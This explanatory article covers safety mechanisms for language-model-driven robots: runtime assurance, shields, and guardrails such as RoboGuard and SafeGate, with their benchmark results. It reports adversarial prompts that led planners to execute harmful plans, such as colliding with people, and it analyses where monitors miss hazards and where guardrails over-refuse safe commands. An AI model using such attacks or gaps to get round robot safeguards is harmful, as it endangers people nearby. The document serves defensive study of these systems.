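# Balancing autonomy and safety in robots driven by language models

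## How language models control robots, and what limits them

A language-model-driven robot gets its plans or movements from a large language model or from a model built on one. Most robots in use today are of an older kind that repeats a single job, such as spraying car bodies or assembling circuit boards. About five million industrial robots are in use, according to *What “Safe Robot” Means* (Rachman, Lemon and Brady, 2026). The newer kind is growing fast from a small base. Manufacturers shipped about 2,500 humanoids in 2024, and a market forecast puts the figure for 2026 at around 82,000.

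A robot with a language model can accept instructions in ordinary words that no programmer prepared it for. This makes it hard to keep safe, because nobody has tested the resulting action in the room where the robot will carry it out. Engineers therefore add programs that block, correct or interrupt the model. Each intervention reduces the robot's autonomy, meaning the share of its work that it does before something blocks it, pauses it or hands the job to a person.

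### Planners and vision-language-action models

Engineers connect language models to robots in two main ways. In one, the language model is a planner. The robot has a fixed set of skills, written as functions such as "go to the kitchen" or "pick up the cup", and the model turns an instruction into a sequence of calls to them. SayCan, an early system of this kind, combined the model's proposals with estimates of what the robot's skills could achieve in its current situation. A person can read such a plan before the robot moves. The drawback, as *Explicit Language Memory for Long-Horizon Planning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) notes, is that someone has to define the skills, and the robot can do nothing that is not on the list.

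The other arrangement uses a vision-language-action model (VLA), which turns camera images and an instruction directly into movements. RT-2, an early VLA, produced movements as tokens, the units language models use to produce text. Later models such as π0 generate continuous trajectories. A VLA needs no list of skills, but its output is a stream of target positions for an arm and a gripper, so there is nothing like a plan for people to read.

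In many current systems, a planner directs a VLA. *What Matters in Orchestrating Robot Policies* (Hu, Shridhar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, describes the loop that these systems share. The planner looks at the scene and issues a short instruction, such as "pick up the red mug". The VLA carries it out over many small movements while the instruction stays fixed. When a stopping condition is met, the planner looks again and issues the next instruction. Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2 family (2026) includes both VLAs that output movement and a reasoning model that, according to Google's *Gemini Robotics ER 2 Preview*, outputs only text and can call functions.

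Hu and colleagues compared three stopping conditions: a fixed timer, a detector that checks whether the subtask has succeeded, and the planner's own estimate of how long the subtask would take. The success detector did consistently well. The planner's estimate did worst, probably because a VLA's movements vary too much between attempts. With a timer, they recommend 4 to 8 seconds between calls to the planner, since longer gaps cause timeouts and shorter ones use too much computing. This matters for safety because the VLA constantly receives new images but may be acting on a decision that is several seconds old. Hu and colleagues also report that training a vision-language model on movement data often badly damages its original ability to reason, so the model that moves the arm may have lost much of the common sense that the planner still has.

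### One instruction, from words to motors

Suppose a household robot hears "clear the table". The table holds two plates, a half-full mug of tea and a phone, and someone is still sitting there.

The planner receives the instruction, some recent images and the contents of the robot's world model, its stored description of the places, objects and people around it. It then produces a plan, such as taking the plates to the sink, then the mug, then the phone. This is the first stage at which a shield can act. A shield is a check between the model and the motors that blocks or replaces unsafe commands. Here it can reject the last step before the robot moves, and it can take a second or two to decide. RoboGuard, a system that checks plans against safety rules, works at this stage.

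Next the VLA receives "pick up the mug" and starts outputting movements. A second shield can sit between the VLA and the motor controller, where there is far less time to check each movement. It doesn't identify objects such as a phone or a sink, but it can slow the arm when the person reaches for the sugar. Control barrier functions, a mathematical way of keeping a machine inside a safe region, belong at this level. The motor controller then turns the approved movement into currents, often with its own force and speed limits.

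A runtime monitor is a program that watches the robot during the task and raises an alarm when it detects a problem. It has to check results, because a correct command can still fail. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, discuss a gripper that closes without securing a cup. The position estimate may have been stale, the grasp unsuitable or the movement late, and the missed grasp alone is not enough to identify the cause.

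After an alarm, the robot switches to a fallback, such as stopping, retreating, putting the object down or asking for help. The right fallback depends on what the robot is doing. Stopping is harmless when the gripper is empty but a poor choice when the robot is holding a mug that is tilting over a phone.

Aircraft engineers have long put safeguards at several levels for a similar reason. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes an unmanned aircraft with separate monitors and backups for mission planning, route management, guidance and basic stability. At each level, engineers can specify dangers that they could not specify at the others. However, a planner and a controller that represent the scene differently, or get out of sync, can together produce unsafe behaviour that neither would have produced alone. *Rethinking Safety for Generalist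 Robots* (Sinha, Dixit and colleagues, 2026) raises this objection to the whole layered design.

### Physical and semantic safety

Sinha and colleagues define physical safety as avoiding unsafe physical states: collisions, falls, dropped objects and excessive force. That definition involves only quantities such as position, speed and force, so engineers can write it as a set of inequalities and prove results about it. Decades of control theory rest on this approach.

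Semantic safety concerns harm that depends on what things are and what they mean. Sinha and colleagues give the examples of serving peanuts to someone with an allergy, handing an uncut blueberry to a one-year-old and leaving a blanket on a space heater. A program that detects only shapes can barely distinguish a blanket on a heater from one on a chair. Nobody can list every such hazard in advance, and nobody has a good mathematical representation of state that includes both joint angles and the fact that small children can choke on blueberries.

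Semantic and physical hazards overlap, because a semantic mistake eventually does physical damage. Sinha and colleagues classify hazards by how much the judgement depends on context and by how long the harm takes to arrive. The delay affects how monitors should be designed. A fast-moving arm can hurt someone at once, and a monitor can detect its speed. A blanket left on a heat source causes no unusual physical state for quite a while, so a monitor that checks only for such states will raise the alarm when the fabric is already smouldering.

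Both kinds of safety get harder when the robot sees only part of a scene that keeps changing. Or (2026), in *Silent Failures in Physical AI*, a review by the founder of the company STATE16, works through a warehouse robot whose stopping distance is

$$d_{stop} = v\tau + \frac{v^2}{2a} + d_{margin}$$

where *v* is speed, *τ* the delay between seeing and braking, and *a* the braking deceleration. At 1.2 m/s, with a delay of 0.25 seconds, braking at 1.6 m/s² and a margin of 0.2 m, the robot needs 0.95 m. If something blocks the camera's view and only 0.8 m of floor is reliably clear, the robot must not continue at that speed. It need not stop either: at 1.0 m/s the same formula gives 0.76 m. But all this assumes that the robot has registered the blocked view. If an old map still shows an empty aisle, the calculation passes, the controller accepts the command and the robot drives on with no error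 anywhere. Or's term for this is a silent failure.

The semantic version has no formula. An image does not show who has an allergy, and a robot without a sense of smell cannot tell that milk has spoiled. Context can also change while the objects look the same. Switching off a building's electricity is safe during scheduled maintenance but dangerous an hour later.

### What the safety terms mean

Researchers have several names for the machinery between model and motors, and the names overlap. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models* (where "world model" means a learned predictor of what an action will lead to), give a clean set of definitions. Take an arm that is about to move quickly towards a person's hand:

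- A **shield** rejects the command or substitutes another one.
- A **safety filter** changes the command as little as possible so that it meets a safety condition. The arm still moves towards its goal, but more slowly or along a slightly different path.
- **Runtime assurance** pairs the unproven controller with a trusted backup and a rule for switching between them. The backup takes over the arm and brakes it.
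- **Recovery** brings a robot that is already in a risky state, but has not yet failed, back to a safe one. The arm withdraws to a clear position.

Other authors define these terms differently. Hobbs and colleagues use "runtime assurance" for the whole family, including filters that never hand control to a backup. *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026) uses "safety filter" almost as broadly, for any combination of a monitor, a fallback policy and an intervention rule. Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati (2026) point out in *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* that a "shield" in formal methods may be a controller that software generates from a logical specification. They add that in robotics "supervisor" often means a certified controller, while in work on language models it often means only a second model that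 criticises the first. A reader therefore can't tell from the label alone whether the mechanism is backed by any proof.

The least confusing convention uses "shield" as the broad term and treats a safety filter as one kind of shield. A fallback is whatever the robot does after an alarm, and it counts as recovery only if it brings the robot to a safe state. Cutting off a command while the robot is in mid-air may not do that.

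### Handing over while the backup still works

In May 2016 a student F-16 pilot lost consciousness in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. His jet dropped from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. A system called Auto GCAS predicted a collision with the ground, rolled the wings level and pulled up, with less than 3,000 feet to spare. Hobbs and colleagues open with this case because the pilot, like a learned controller in a robot, was capable and usually right but could not be verified in advance.

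The standard design for such a system is the Simplex architecture. It has a high-performance controller that nobody has proved safe, a simple backup controller that engineers trust, and a decision module that switches between them. The decision module checks whether the backup could still keep the robot safe after the next command. Checking only whether the robot is safe now would not be enough, because a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour has not crashed yet but can no longer stop in time.

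Hobbs and colleagues separate two sets of states accordingly. The constraint set contains every state in which no rule is broken at that moment. The safe set, which lies inside it, contains the states from which the available control can keep all later states within the rules. For a robot at distance *d* from a wall, with maximum braking *a*, the boundary of the safe set is the speed

$$v_{max} = \sqrt{2ad}$$

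With Or's braking of 1.6 m/s² and 0.8 m of clear floor, this gives a speed limit of 1.6 m/s. Including the quarter-second sensing delay and the 0.2 m safety margin lowers the limit to about 1.04 m/s. In this example, the delay and margin reduce the robot's permitted speed by about a third, even if the language model makes no mistakes.

A common version of the check runs as follows at every time step:

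1. Take the command that the unproven controller proposes.
2. Compute the state to which it would lead.
3. Simulate the backup from that state, and see whether it stays within the limits and reaches a condition it can hold indefinitely, such as a standstill.
4. If it does, pass the command on. If it does not, run the backup now.

The argument for safety is by induction. Suppose the robot starts in a state from which the backup works, and the module allows a command only if it leads to another such state. When the module blocks a command, the backup therefore still works from the robot's current state. Real checks happen at intervals, so a common precaution, described in *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020), is to shrink the region of allowed states by a margin that reflects how fast the state can change and how long one step lasts.

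That argument holds regardless of how the first controller works. The controller could be a pilot or a VLA, and engineers can replace the VLA with a newer one without repeating the proof, which makes runtime assurance attractive for robots driven by language models. The argument does depend on correct measurements, an accurate model of the robot's motion, a check that finishes in time and a backup that performs as expected. Wang and colleagues warn about shared inputs, because a filter that reads the same corrupted camera stream as the planner can repeat the planner's error. The method also needs limits that engineers can write as conditions on a state, so it suits physical safety but does not by itself address hazards like the blanket on the heater.

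The larger the safe set, the more autonomy the robot keeps. Engineers can compute this set in advance, which makes the check fast but tends to exclude many safe states. Simulating the backup during operation recovers some of those states but requires more computing and is more sensitive to forecasting errors. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026) compares designs by the size of the set of states in which the filter leaves the original command unchanged.

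Designers must also decide when the module should give control back. If it does so as soon as the danger condition clears, the robot may switch rapidly back and forth between two controllers and wear out its motors. If it waits for a separate release condition, such as a person's approval, the robot stands idle for longer.

### When an intervention is worth its cost

Let *p* be the probability that the robot causes an accident if it carries on. An intervention costs *S* whether or not the danger was real: lost time, an unfinished task, an annoyed customer. An unprevented accident costs *L*. Carrying on costs *pL* on average, so intervening is the cheaper choice when *pL* is greater than *S*, which is to say when

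$$p > \frac{S}{L}$$

If a pause wastes half a minute of someone's time and a broken mug wastes ten minutes, the robot should pause when the chance of breaking the mug exceeds 5%. For a scald, counted as 10,000 minutes, the threshold drops to 1 in 20,000. One robot at one table thus needs very different thresholds for different hazards. Hobbs and colleagues make the same contrast between machines. A lift door that reopens for no reason is a small nuisance, since people can take the stairs, but a fighter jet that pulls up for no reason may wreck its mission.

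This rule assumes that the intervention always works and never hurts anyone. If the fallback itself causes harm with probability *q*, at a cost of *H*, the condition becomes

$$p > \frac{S + qH}{L}$$

If freezing the arm spills the hot tea on the person once in every hundred times, *H* equals *L*. This small flaw in the fallback raises the threshold for the scald about 200-fold, from 1 in 20,000 to slightly more than 1 in 100. Lateness also raises the threshold, which doubles if the fallback comes in time to prevent only half of the accidents.

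The designers of the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) ranked preventing collisions third among its requirements, although that is its purpose. The system must first do no harm, and then must not interfere. It does not activate during aerial refuelling or when the aircraft is flying too slowly for the avoidance manoeuvre.

In practice nobody hands the robot the value of *p*. It has a monitor that either raises an alarm or stays silent, and what an alarm means depends heavily on how rare danger is. Take a monitor that detects 95% of dangerous moments and raises a false alarm in 5% of safe ones, on a robot that is in danger 1% of the time. Over 10,000 moments:

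| | Danger | No danger | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Alarm | 95 | 495 | 590 |
| No alarm | 5 | 9,405 | 9,410 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Only 95 of the 590 alarms are real, or about 16%. If danger were present in 0.1% of moments instead of 1%, about 2% of alarms would be real. To make half the alarms real with danger present in 1% of moments, engineers would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 5% to just under 1%.

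A monitor like this can still be useful. Suppose for simplicity that every dangerous moment leads to an accident unless something intervenes. The alarm then raises *p* from 1% to 16%, well above the 5% threshold for the mug, so the robot should pause even though five pauses in six are needless. For the scald, the threshold with a harmless fallback was 1 in 20,000, but even when the alarm is silent, *p* falls only to about 0.05%, or 1 in 1,900. On that evidence the robot should not move hot tea near a person, whether or not the alarm sounds. If the fallback is so risky that its threshold is above 16%, the robot would do better to continue despite the alarm or look for a safer fallback.

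People may not tolerate needless pauses, even when the arithmetic justifies them. If each moment lasts one second, the monitor in the example produces a false alarm about every 20 seconds. (In real monitors, false alarms tend to come in clusters, so there would be fewer separate interruptions.) During the development of Auto GCAS, one pilot said that a single false pull-up would probably lead pilots to switch the system off. The engineers had test pilots fly at the ground and pull up when they felt they had to. From these tests they concluded that an automatic recovery isn't a nuisance if it starts with less than 1.5 seconds left. But *Who Improves the Robot?* (2026) warns that raising an alarm threshold merely to reduce interventions can hide a decline in safety.

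Scale makes these problems worse. Rachman and colleagues observe that a robot that acts as intended 99% of the time is a technical feat, but at 10,000 movements a day it still makes 100 mistakes. Most will be harmless, such as a plate set down crooked or a grasp that needs a second try. But if one mistake in a hundred is dangerous, each robot makes one dangerous mistake a day. Errors also add up within a task. If clearing the table takes 20 movements, each 99% reliable and independent of the others, the robot finishes without a mistake about 82% of the time.

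### Measuring both sides of the trade-off

A safeguard that blocks every action prevents every accident the robot could cause by moving, so the number of accidents prevented is hard to interpret without knowing how much work the robot completed. Five measures cover most of what is needed to assess both.

*Unsafe actions executed* is the share of unsafe commands or plans that the robot carries out despite its safeguards. A useful proposed refinement is to count an intervention as a success only if it arrives before the robot is physically committed to the movement. *Safe tasks completed* is the share of harmless tasks that the robot finishes with the safeguards switched on, which shows whether they block too much.

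*False alarms* are interventions when nothing dangerous was happening. A false-alarm rate needs a stated denominator. The monitor in the table raises an alarm in 5% of safe moments, and 84% of its alarms are false, so a developer could correctly quote either figure. A rate per task would be different again, because a long task has many moments when a false alarm could occur.

*Delay*, or latency, is the time between an event and the system's response to it. A robot moving at 1.2 m/s travels another 12 cm for every additional tenth of a second of delay.

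The number of *requests for help* shows how often a robot hands a decision to a person. Gao and colleagues measure autonomy by how much a robot depends on human assistance, but they note that withholding assistance the robot needs can undermine both safety and the task. Sinha and colleagues expect overly cautious robots to overwhelm their operators with requests and to add delay while they wait for an answer.

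## RoboGuard and the checking of plans before a robot moves

The hard part of checking a plan is writing the rules. A program can check a plan only against exact rules, so "do not hurt anyone" has to be turned into statements about particular rooms, tools and people. The main designs differ in who or what writes those statements.

### The safety chip

*Plug in the Safety Chip*, a 2023 paper by Yang, Raman and colleagues at Brown University, proposed a module that engineers could attach to any robot that uses a language model as its planner. A designer states each constraint in English, for example that the robot must close the fridge if it has opened it. A language model translates the sentence into linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about the order of events. A human expert checks and corrects the formula, which is easier than writing one from scratch. Software turns the approved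 formulas into an automaton, a state machine that tracks whether the rules still hold. If the planner proposes an action that would break a rule, the module blocks it and sends the planner an explanation, and the planner tries again.

Yang and colleagues tested this on 20 household tasks in a simulator, with up to five constraints per task and GPT-4 as the planner. In the more realistic of their two sets of tasks, a planner that was not given the constraints satisfied them all in 30% of runs. Putting the constraints in its prompt raised this to 56%. Using the chip raised it to 94%, or 100% when experts had checked the formulas. The expert check also raised task success from 88% to 98%, because mistranslated rules had been blocking legitimate steps.

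The gap widened in tests on a real Spot, a four-legged robot, with up to ten constraints per task. With the chip, every run was safe and 98% succeeded. With the constraints only in the prompt, the planner also succeeded in 98% of runs, but only 34% were safe, and no run with more than five constraints was safe.

These results assume that the robot always knows the true state of the objects around it, that the expert catches every mistranslation and that nothing breaks mechanically. The constraints also refer to places and objects that the designer knew about beforehand. A robot would need new formulas, approved by an expert, before it could do anything in an unfamiliar building.

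### How RoboGuard writes its own rules

RoboGuard replaces the expert with a second language model. Its designers, at the University of Pennsylvania and Carnegie Mellon University, wanted a shield that could adapt its rules while the robot explores. *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) describes the design, and a journal version followed in 2026. RoboGuard works in five steps.

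1. Before deployment, a designer writes a few general rules and lists the functions that the robot can perform. The main experiments used three rules: respect privacy, do not physically harm anyone, and avoid potentially hazardous areas.
2. During the task, the robot builds its world model as a graph. Some nodes are regions where it can drive, and others are objects, a category that includes people. A link between two regions means that the robot can travel between them, and a link between an object and a region means that it can reach the object from there.
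3. A separate language model, the "root of trust", receives the rules, the functions and the graph. It never receives the user's prompt, so a user who talks the planner into something dangerous has no way to talk to the model that writes the rules. This model applies each rule to the current map step by step and outputs a list of constraints, with a reason for each.
4. Software joins the constraints into a single formula, $\phi_{safe} = \phi^{(1)} \wedge \phi^{(2)} \wedge \dots \wedge \phi^{(n)}$, which holds only if every one of them holds.
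5. Software converts that formula into an automaton and runs the planner's proposed steps through it. The automaton ends in a state that either accepts the plan or rejects it.

Language models write both the plan and the constraints, but ordinary software compares the two. The software always returns the same verdict for the same plan and constraints, however persuasive the user was.

### Checking a plan with temporal logic

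Linear temporal logic adds a few symbols for time to the usual "not", "and" and "if". In RoboGuard, the basic statements are commands to the robot, such as `goto(doorway_1)`, and each command in the plan counts as one step.

| Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `!a` | *a* does not hold at this step |
| `a & b` | *a* and *b* both hold |
| `a -> b` | if *a* holds, so does *b* |
| `X a` | *a* holds at the next step |
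| `F a` | *a* holds now or at some later step |
| `G a` | *a* holds at every step from now on |
| `a U b` | *b* holds at some point, and *a* holds at every step until then |

It is easy to write a formula that means slightly the wrong thing. The obvious translation of "Don't go to kitchen before bathroom", a constraint from the Brown experiments, is `!kitchen U bathroom`, where `U` means "until". But "until" requires its second half to happen, so the robot must eventually visit the bathroom, even if it has no reason to enter either room. Expressing the intended rule takes an extra clause to cover the case where the robot never enters the kitchen.

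In one of RoboGuard's published examples, the map contains several people, a knife, a hammer, a drill and a doorway. One of the people is in a region labelled `ground_21`. The trusted model's output includes these three constraints:

```
G(!goto(ground_21))
G(!inspect(drill_1))
G(goto(doorway_1) -> F(!goto(doorway_1)))
```

The robot must never go to the region where the person is, because it might hit them. It must never inspect the drill, because a drill could hurt someone. If it goes to the doorway, it must later do something else so that it doesn't block the way out.

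An automaton for these three constraints needs only three states. The robot is in *clear* when it has broken no rule and no rule requires a further step. It is in *doorway* when it has gone to the doorway and not yet moved on. It is in *violated* when it has done something forbidden, which no later step can undo. A plan passes only if it ends in *clear*. The first row below traces a plan to go to the doorway and then inspect the drill, and the other rows show two variations.

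| Step 1 | Step 2 | States | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| `goto(doorway_1)` | `inspect(drill_1)` | clear → doorway → violated | reject |
| `goto(doorway_1)` | `inspect(plant_1)` | clear → doorway → clear | accept |
| `goto(doorway_1)` | none | clear → doorway | reject |

The third plan fails because it would leave the robot parked in the exit, even though its only step is permitted. A simple list of forbidden actions could not express this constraint.

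The same example also shows that the exact wording of constraints matters. The doorway constraint refers to commands, not the robot's location, so if the second step were to inspect the door itself, the formula would hold while the robot stayed in the doorway. The constraint protecting the person mentions only `goto`, but the planner's `map_region` function also drives the robot to a region. A plan that used `map_region` would pass unless RoboGuard's translation treats the two functions as equivalent. Another constraint forbids going to `construction_1`, but the region is named `construction_area_1` on the map. That may be a slip in the printed example, and it would have done no harm there, because a person was standing in the area and a separate constraint already kept the robot out. But a rule about a place that isn't on the map blocks nothing, and the automaton cannot detect the mistake.

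### What the experiments found

Ravichandran and colleagues chose seven harmful behaviours, including colliding with a person, blocking an emergency exit, entering a hazardous area and covertly watching someone. They wrote ten versions of each request and tried all 70 in each of three simulated environments (small indoor, large indoor and outdoor), for 210 trials per condition. They made the simulated maps by randomly adding or removing regions and objects in real maps that a robot had made of a laboratory, an office floor and an office park.

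The planner, which used GPT-4o, refused nearly all of the harmful requests when they were stated plainly, but under the most effective adversarial prompts it produced and executed unsafe plans in 92.3% of trials. RoboGuard cut this rate to 2.3%, or about five trials in 210. The rate rose to 5.2% when the attacker could also see the map and RoboGuard's constraints.

They then repeated the test on a Clearpath Jackal, a small wheeled robot with a depth camera and a laser scanner, using five versions of each request. The robot carried out all 35 adversarial requests without RoboGuard and none with it. RoboGuard did better on the real robot than in simulation because the simulated scenes were harder. Blocking all 35 requests is still compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 8% at the 95% confidence level, and the requests were variations on only seven ideas.

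Since the automaton enforces whatever constraints it receives, the remaining failures came from constraints that the trusted model got wrong or never wrote. Some involved rules about timing, and others involved objects with two uses, such as a hammer, which can also be a weapon. In the office-building tests, removing the model's step-by-step reasoning raised the share of unsafe plans executed from 4.3% to 12.8%. Making its output more random as well raised the share to 25.7%, although the same randomness caused no measurable increase when the model reasoned first.

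Ravichandran and colleagues also prove that the final stage always returns a plan that is safe "as determined by the safety specifications". The proof is sound but covers only the second half of the system. If a constraint about the hammer is missing, the theorem still holds, because the plan satisfies every constraint that exists. The safety chip has the same limit, but an expert has read its constraints.

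The guarantee also covers only what is on the map. In one of the Jackal trials, the planner had instructions to find a person and collide with them. The map was empty at first, so RoboGuard wrote no constraints and let the robot explore. Once the robot had seen a person and added them to the map, RoboGuard wrote a constraint and blocked the approach. The constraint came in time in this trial, but RoboGuard cannot protect a person who steps out from behind a door until the camera has seen them, the mapping software has added them and the trusted model has written a new constraint. If the camera misses the person, RoboGuard offers them no protection.

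### What a rejected plan leaves of the task

Ravichandran and colleagues describe RoboGuard as following the user's wishes as far as safety allows, but their published algorithm is simpler. It returns the plan if the plan passes and otherwise returns the safety specification, $\phi_{safe}$, in its place.

That specification lists only what the robot must not do and doesn't include what the user wanted, so a robot that stays still satisfies all three constraints in the example above. Suppose a user asks the robot to check the plant, count the chairs and look at the drill. The third item breaks a rule, so the algorithm discards the whole plan, including the two harmless items. RoboGuard is a shield but not a safety filter, because it doesn't look for the smallest change that would make the plan acceptable.

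In practice the robot need not stand idle, because the planner can propose another plan. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a later comparison of such shields, lists RoboGuard among the designs that report a violation to the planner and ask for a new plan. The user may then still get the plant and the chairs. But the planner has to find an acceptable plan, which the theorem does not guarantee, and each attempt takes more time.

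*Safe Task Completion via Graph-Based Planning for LLM-Powered Robots* (Taheri, Taban and colleagues, 2026) addresses this loss with a system called RuleGraph, which splits an instruction into parts, judges each part in the context of the whole, drops the harmful ones and plans for the rest. It first makes a separate plan for each relevant rule, then merges the plans in stages until a single plan satisfies all the rules. One test instruction combined a harmless request to put an oven mitt on the counter with a dangerous one to leave the oven on with its door open. RoboGuard let the dangerous part through, while another checker, SafePlan, refused the whole instruction. RuleGraph is meant to drop the oven request and plan only for moving the mitt.

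On 97 long instructions of this mixed kind, RuleGraph carried out none of the harmful parts and completed the legitimate task in 83.5% of cases. On RoboGuard's benchmark, the completion rate was 98.6%. But RuleGraph replaces the automaton with a language model that judges whether each plan obeys the rules, so there is no proof that a plan obeys even the rules the system has written down. A long instruction also needs many more calls to the model.

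### Whether safety cost nothing

RoboGuard completed 100% of the safe tasks in its tests, both in simulation and on the Jackal, and Ravichandran and colleagues conclude that the protection did not make the planner less useful. The evidence for this is weak because there were only ten safe tasks, with outdoor counterparts. Even if they were a random sample of what people ask robots to do, ten successes out of ten would be compatible with a true failure rate of up to 26%.

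The tasks were also easy for a system like this. The robot had to inspect a plant, find somewhere to sit, count the chairs and say whether the television was broken. None required it to approach a person or handle anything sharp, so they hardly test whether the rules are too strict.

The published constraints suggest that RoboGuard would often block useful tasks. `G(!inspect(drill_1))` would stop a maintenance robot from inspecting a drill. The privacy rule produced constraints against inspecting any person in the scene, so a robot could not check whether someone on the floor was hurt. Because the collision constraints ban the robot from every region with a person in it, it could not bring anyone a parcel.

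RoboGuard lets designers change the rules to suit the job. For a simulated disaster, Ravichandran and colleagues replaced the three rules with two: do not obstruct first responders, and avoid hazardous areas. The safe tasks included "Go triage the people in the scene", which the original constraints on approaching and inspecting people would have blocked. For a construction site, they kept the rules on privacy and harm but dropped the one on hazardous areas. All safe tasks succeeded in both settings, and only one unsafe behaviour got through. The rules are easy to adapt, but someone has to know in advance which job the robot is doing. The disaster robot works because its designer removed the general rules against harming people and invading their privacy. No single list would suit a household robot that fetches tools in the morning and looks after a toddler in the afternoon.

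Tests by other groups suggest that RoboGuard also blocks safe commands. In *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems*, Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026) ran it on their own benchmark of 230 robot commands. It blocked 21 of the 83 safe commands (25.3%) and allowed 39% of the unsafe ones.

RoboGuard did even worse in the benchmark by Wang and colleagues. They gave a simulated household robot 300 unsafe instructions, covering dangers such as fire, electric shock and poisoning, under several kinds of adversarial prompt. With GPT-4o as the planner, RoboGuard failed to intervene in 82% of the unsafe episodes. The robot still caused the intended hazard in only 23.9% of episodes, partly because many dangerous plans fail on their own. Without a shield, it did so in 47.7%. RoboGuard's interventions can't account for the whole drop of about 24 percentage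 points, because they occurred in only 18% of episodes and could have prevented hazards in at most that share. The rest must have some other source, perhaps variation between runs of the planner.

RoboGuard stopped nearly every unsafe plan in its designers' tests but missed many in the household benchmark. One likely reason is that its trusted model never sees the request. This separation makes RoboGuard hard to manipulate, but it also means the model has to anticipate every hazard from the map alone. That is manageable for a wheeled robot that can only drive to places and look at things. The robot in the household benchmark has 17 skills and a house full of objects, and many of the dangers come from combinations, such as a particular object in a particular appliance. Nobody can list them all in advance, and the prompt instructs the trusted model not to be "too conservative".

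Giving a shield an image of the scene does not necessarily help it catch unsafe requests. Wang and colleagues also tested EMBGuard, a model trained to classify requests as safe or unsafe. It missed 33% of unsafe episodes when it checked only the text of the instruction, and 64% when it also received the camera image.

RoboGuard's designers do not present it as sufficient either. One of them, Hamed Hassani, says in Penn Engineering's *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer* (2026), "Safety can't rest on a single guardrail at the end". He and his colleagues recommend checks at several stages, training data about safety, and written "constitutions" in the model's prompt.

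### SafeGate: asking first, then attaching conditions

SafeGate's designers created the benchmark on which RoboGuard blocked a quarter of the safe commands. SafeGate, a system from April 2026, checks the command itself and decides whether the planner should receive it. It can authorise the command, reject it or defer it, which usually means asking the user a question.

Given the command "bring the hot coffee to my daughter", a language model checks for hazards at three levels: the command alone, the surroundings and the robot's information about the person. At each level it checks for physical injury, psychological harm, the limits of the robot's abilities and dangerous consequences after the task is over, which makes twelve combinations. It also lists missing information, such as the daughter's age, which matters a great deal here.

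Software then matches each hazard to a template from a human-written library and applies fixed rules in order. If a severe hazard cannot be prevented, as when someone tells the robot to throw a knife at a person, SafeGate rejects the command. If a critical fact is missing, SafeGate asks for it. If the library has no template for a hazard, SafeGate stops until the user helps create one. Otherwise it authorises the command.

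An authorised command comes with a "task safety contract" made up of invariants, guards and abort conditions. For the coffee, an invariant might be that the cup stays upright. A guard might require the daughter to be seated before the robot hands her the cup, and an abort condition might be a child running into the robot's path. SafeGate checks the plan against the contract before the robot starts. During the task, it checks the guards and abort conditions before each action, and the invariants and abort conditions after it. RoboGuard's plan check doesn't cover what happens during the task, when a plan that looked safe can become dangerous, for example if the cup tips.

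After any violation, the robot halts and SafeGate rejects every later action. This prevents the planner from overriding the safeguard, but a robot holding a tilting cup of coffee freezes with the cup still tilted.

On the 230 commands, SafeGate authorised none of the 100 unsafe ones and 92.8% of the safe ones. GPT-4o, prompted to make the same three-way decision, also authorised no unsafe commands but only 51.8% of the safe ones, mostly because it kept asking questions about routine jobs. Gemini 2.5 Flash authorised 12% of the safe ones. The structure around the language model therefore let the robot act on many more safe commands without authorising any unsafe ones.

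SafeGate did less well on ambiguous commands, where the right response is to ask for clarification. It asked about only 28.3% of them, compared with 91.3% for GPT-4o. Obi and colleagues accept that the way SafeGate defers "needs further work".

The results also warrant caution because the team that designed SafeGate built the benchmark and wrote the first set of hazard templates. The gate follows fixed rules, but a language model supplies the list of hazards, so the gate doesn't check for hazards the model leaves out. The benchmark tested only the decision to accept a command. The evidence for the contracts comes from trials on a real robot, for which Obi and colleagues give no numbers.

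When hazardous requests are rare, needless refusals pile up, as a monitor's false alarms do. If 100 of 10,000 requests were hazardous and the benchmark rates held, RoboGuard would stop 61 of the hazardous requests and block about 2,500 of the 9,900 harmless ones. SafeGate, the better system, would stop all 100 and hold up about 720 harmless ones, so about seven in eight of its interventions would be unnecessary. Two thirds of those 720 would be held up by questions a user could answer or by gaps in the template library, and the rest would be refused outright.

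### A governance layer that keeps watching

In the same month, *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) proposed a "runtime governance layer" that stays active after the robot starts moving and can do more than halt it. The planner may request only "capabilities", each described by the permissions it needs, how risky it is and how to undo it. The entry for grasping an object, for instance, gives "release and retract" as the way to undo the grasp.

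The layer checks whether the capability is allowed in the current setting. It can then permit the request, refuse it, modify it or pass it to a person. For example, it might allow a grasp near people but reduce the speed and force. While the robot works, a monitor checks for problems such as excessive force, a failed grasp or a person coming too close. If it detects one, a recovery manager can pause the task, retry a limited number of times, return the robot to an earlier safe state or hand control to a person.

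Qin and colleagues tested the layer in 1,000 simulated trials with an arm on a mobile base. It stopped 96.2% of unauthorised actions and refused no authorised ones. Their reimplementation of RoboGuard's approach scored the same, so the new layer has no advantage before the robot moves. During execution, the layer detected 61.3% of violations, while the RoboGuard-style version, which had no monitor, detected none. The layer also recovered from 90.7% of failures, compared with 38.3% for the RoboGuard-style version. Rolling back to a safe state succeeded in only 53.3% of cases, partly because some actions cannot be undone.

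The 61.3% detection rate mostly reproduces probabilities that the experimenters chose in advance. The simulated monitor had no real sensors to interpret. It detected each violation at random, with a probability between 0.3 and 0.9 depending on the setting, and those probabilities averaged 0.6. The simulation is useful for testing what happens after a detection, but it doesn't show how well a monitor would work on a real robot.

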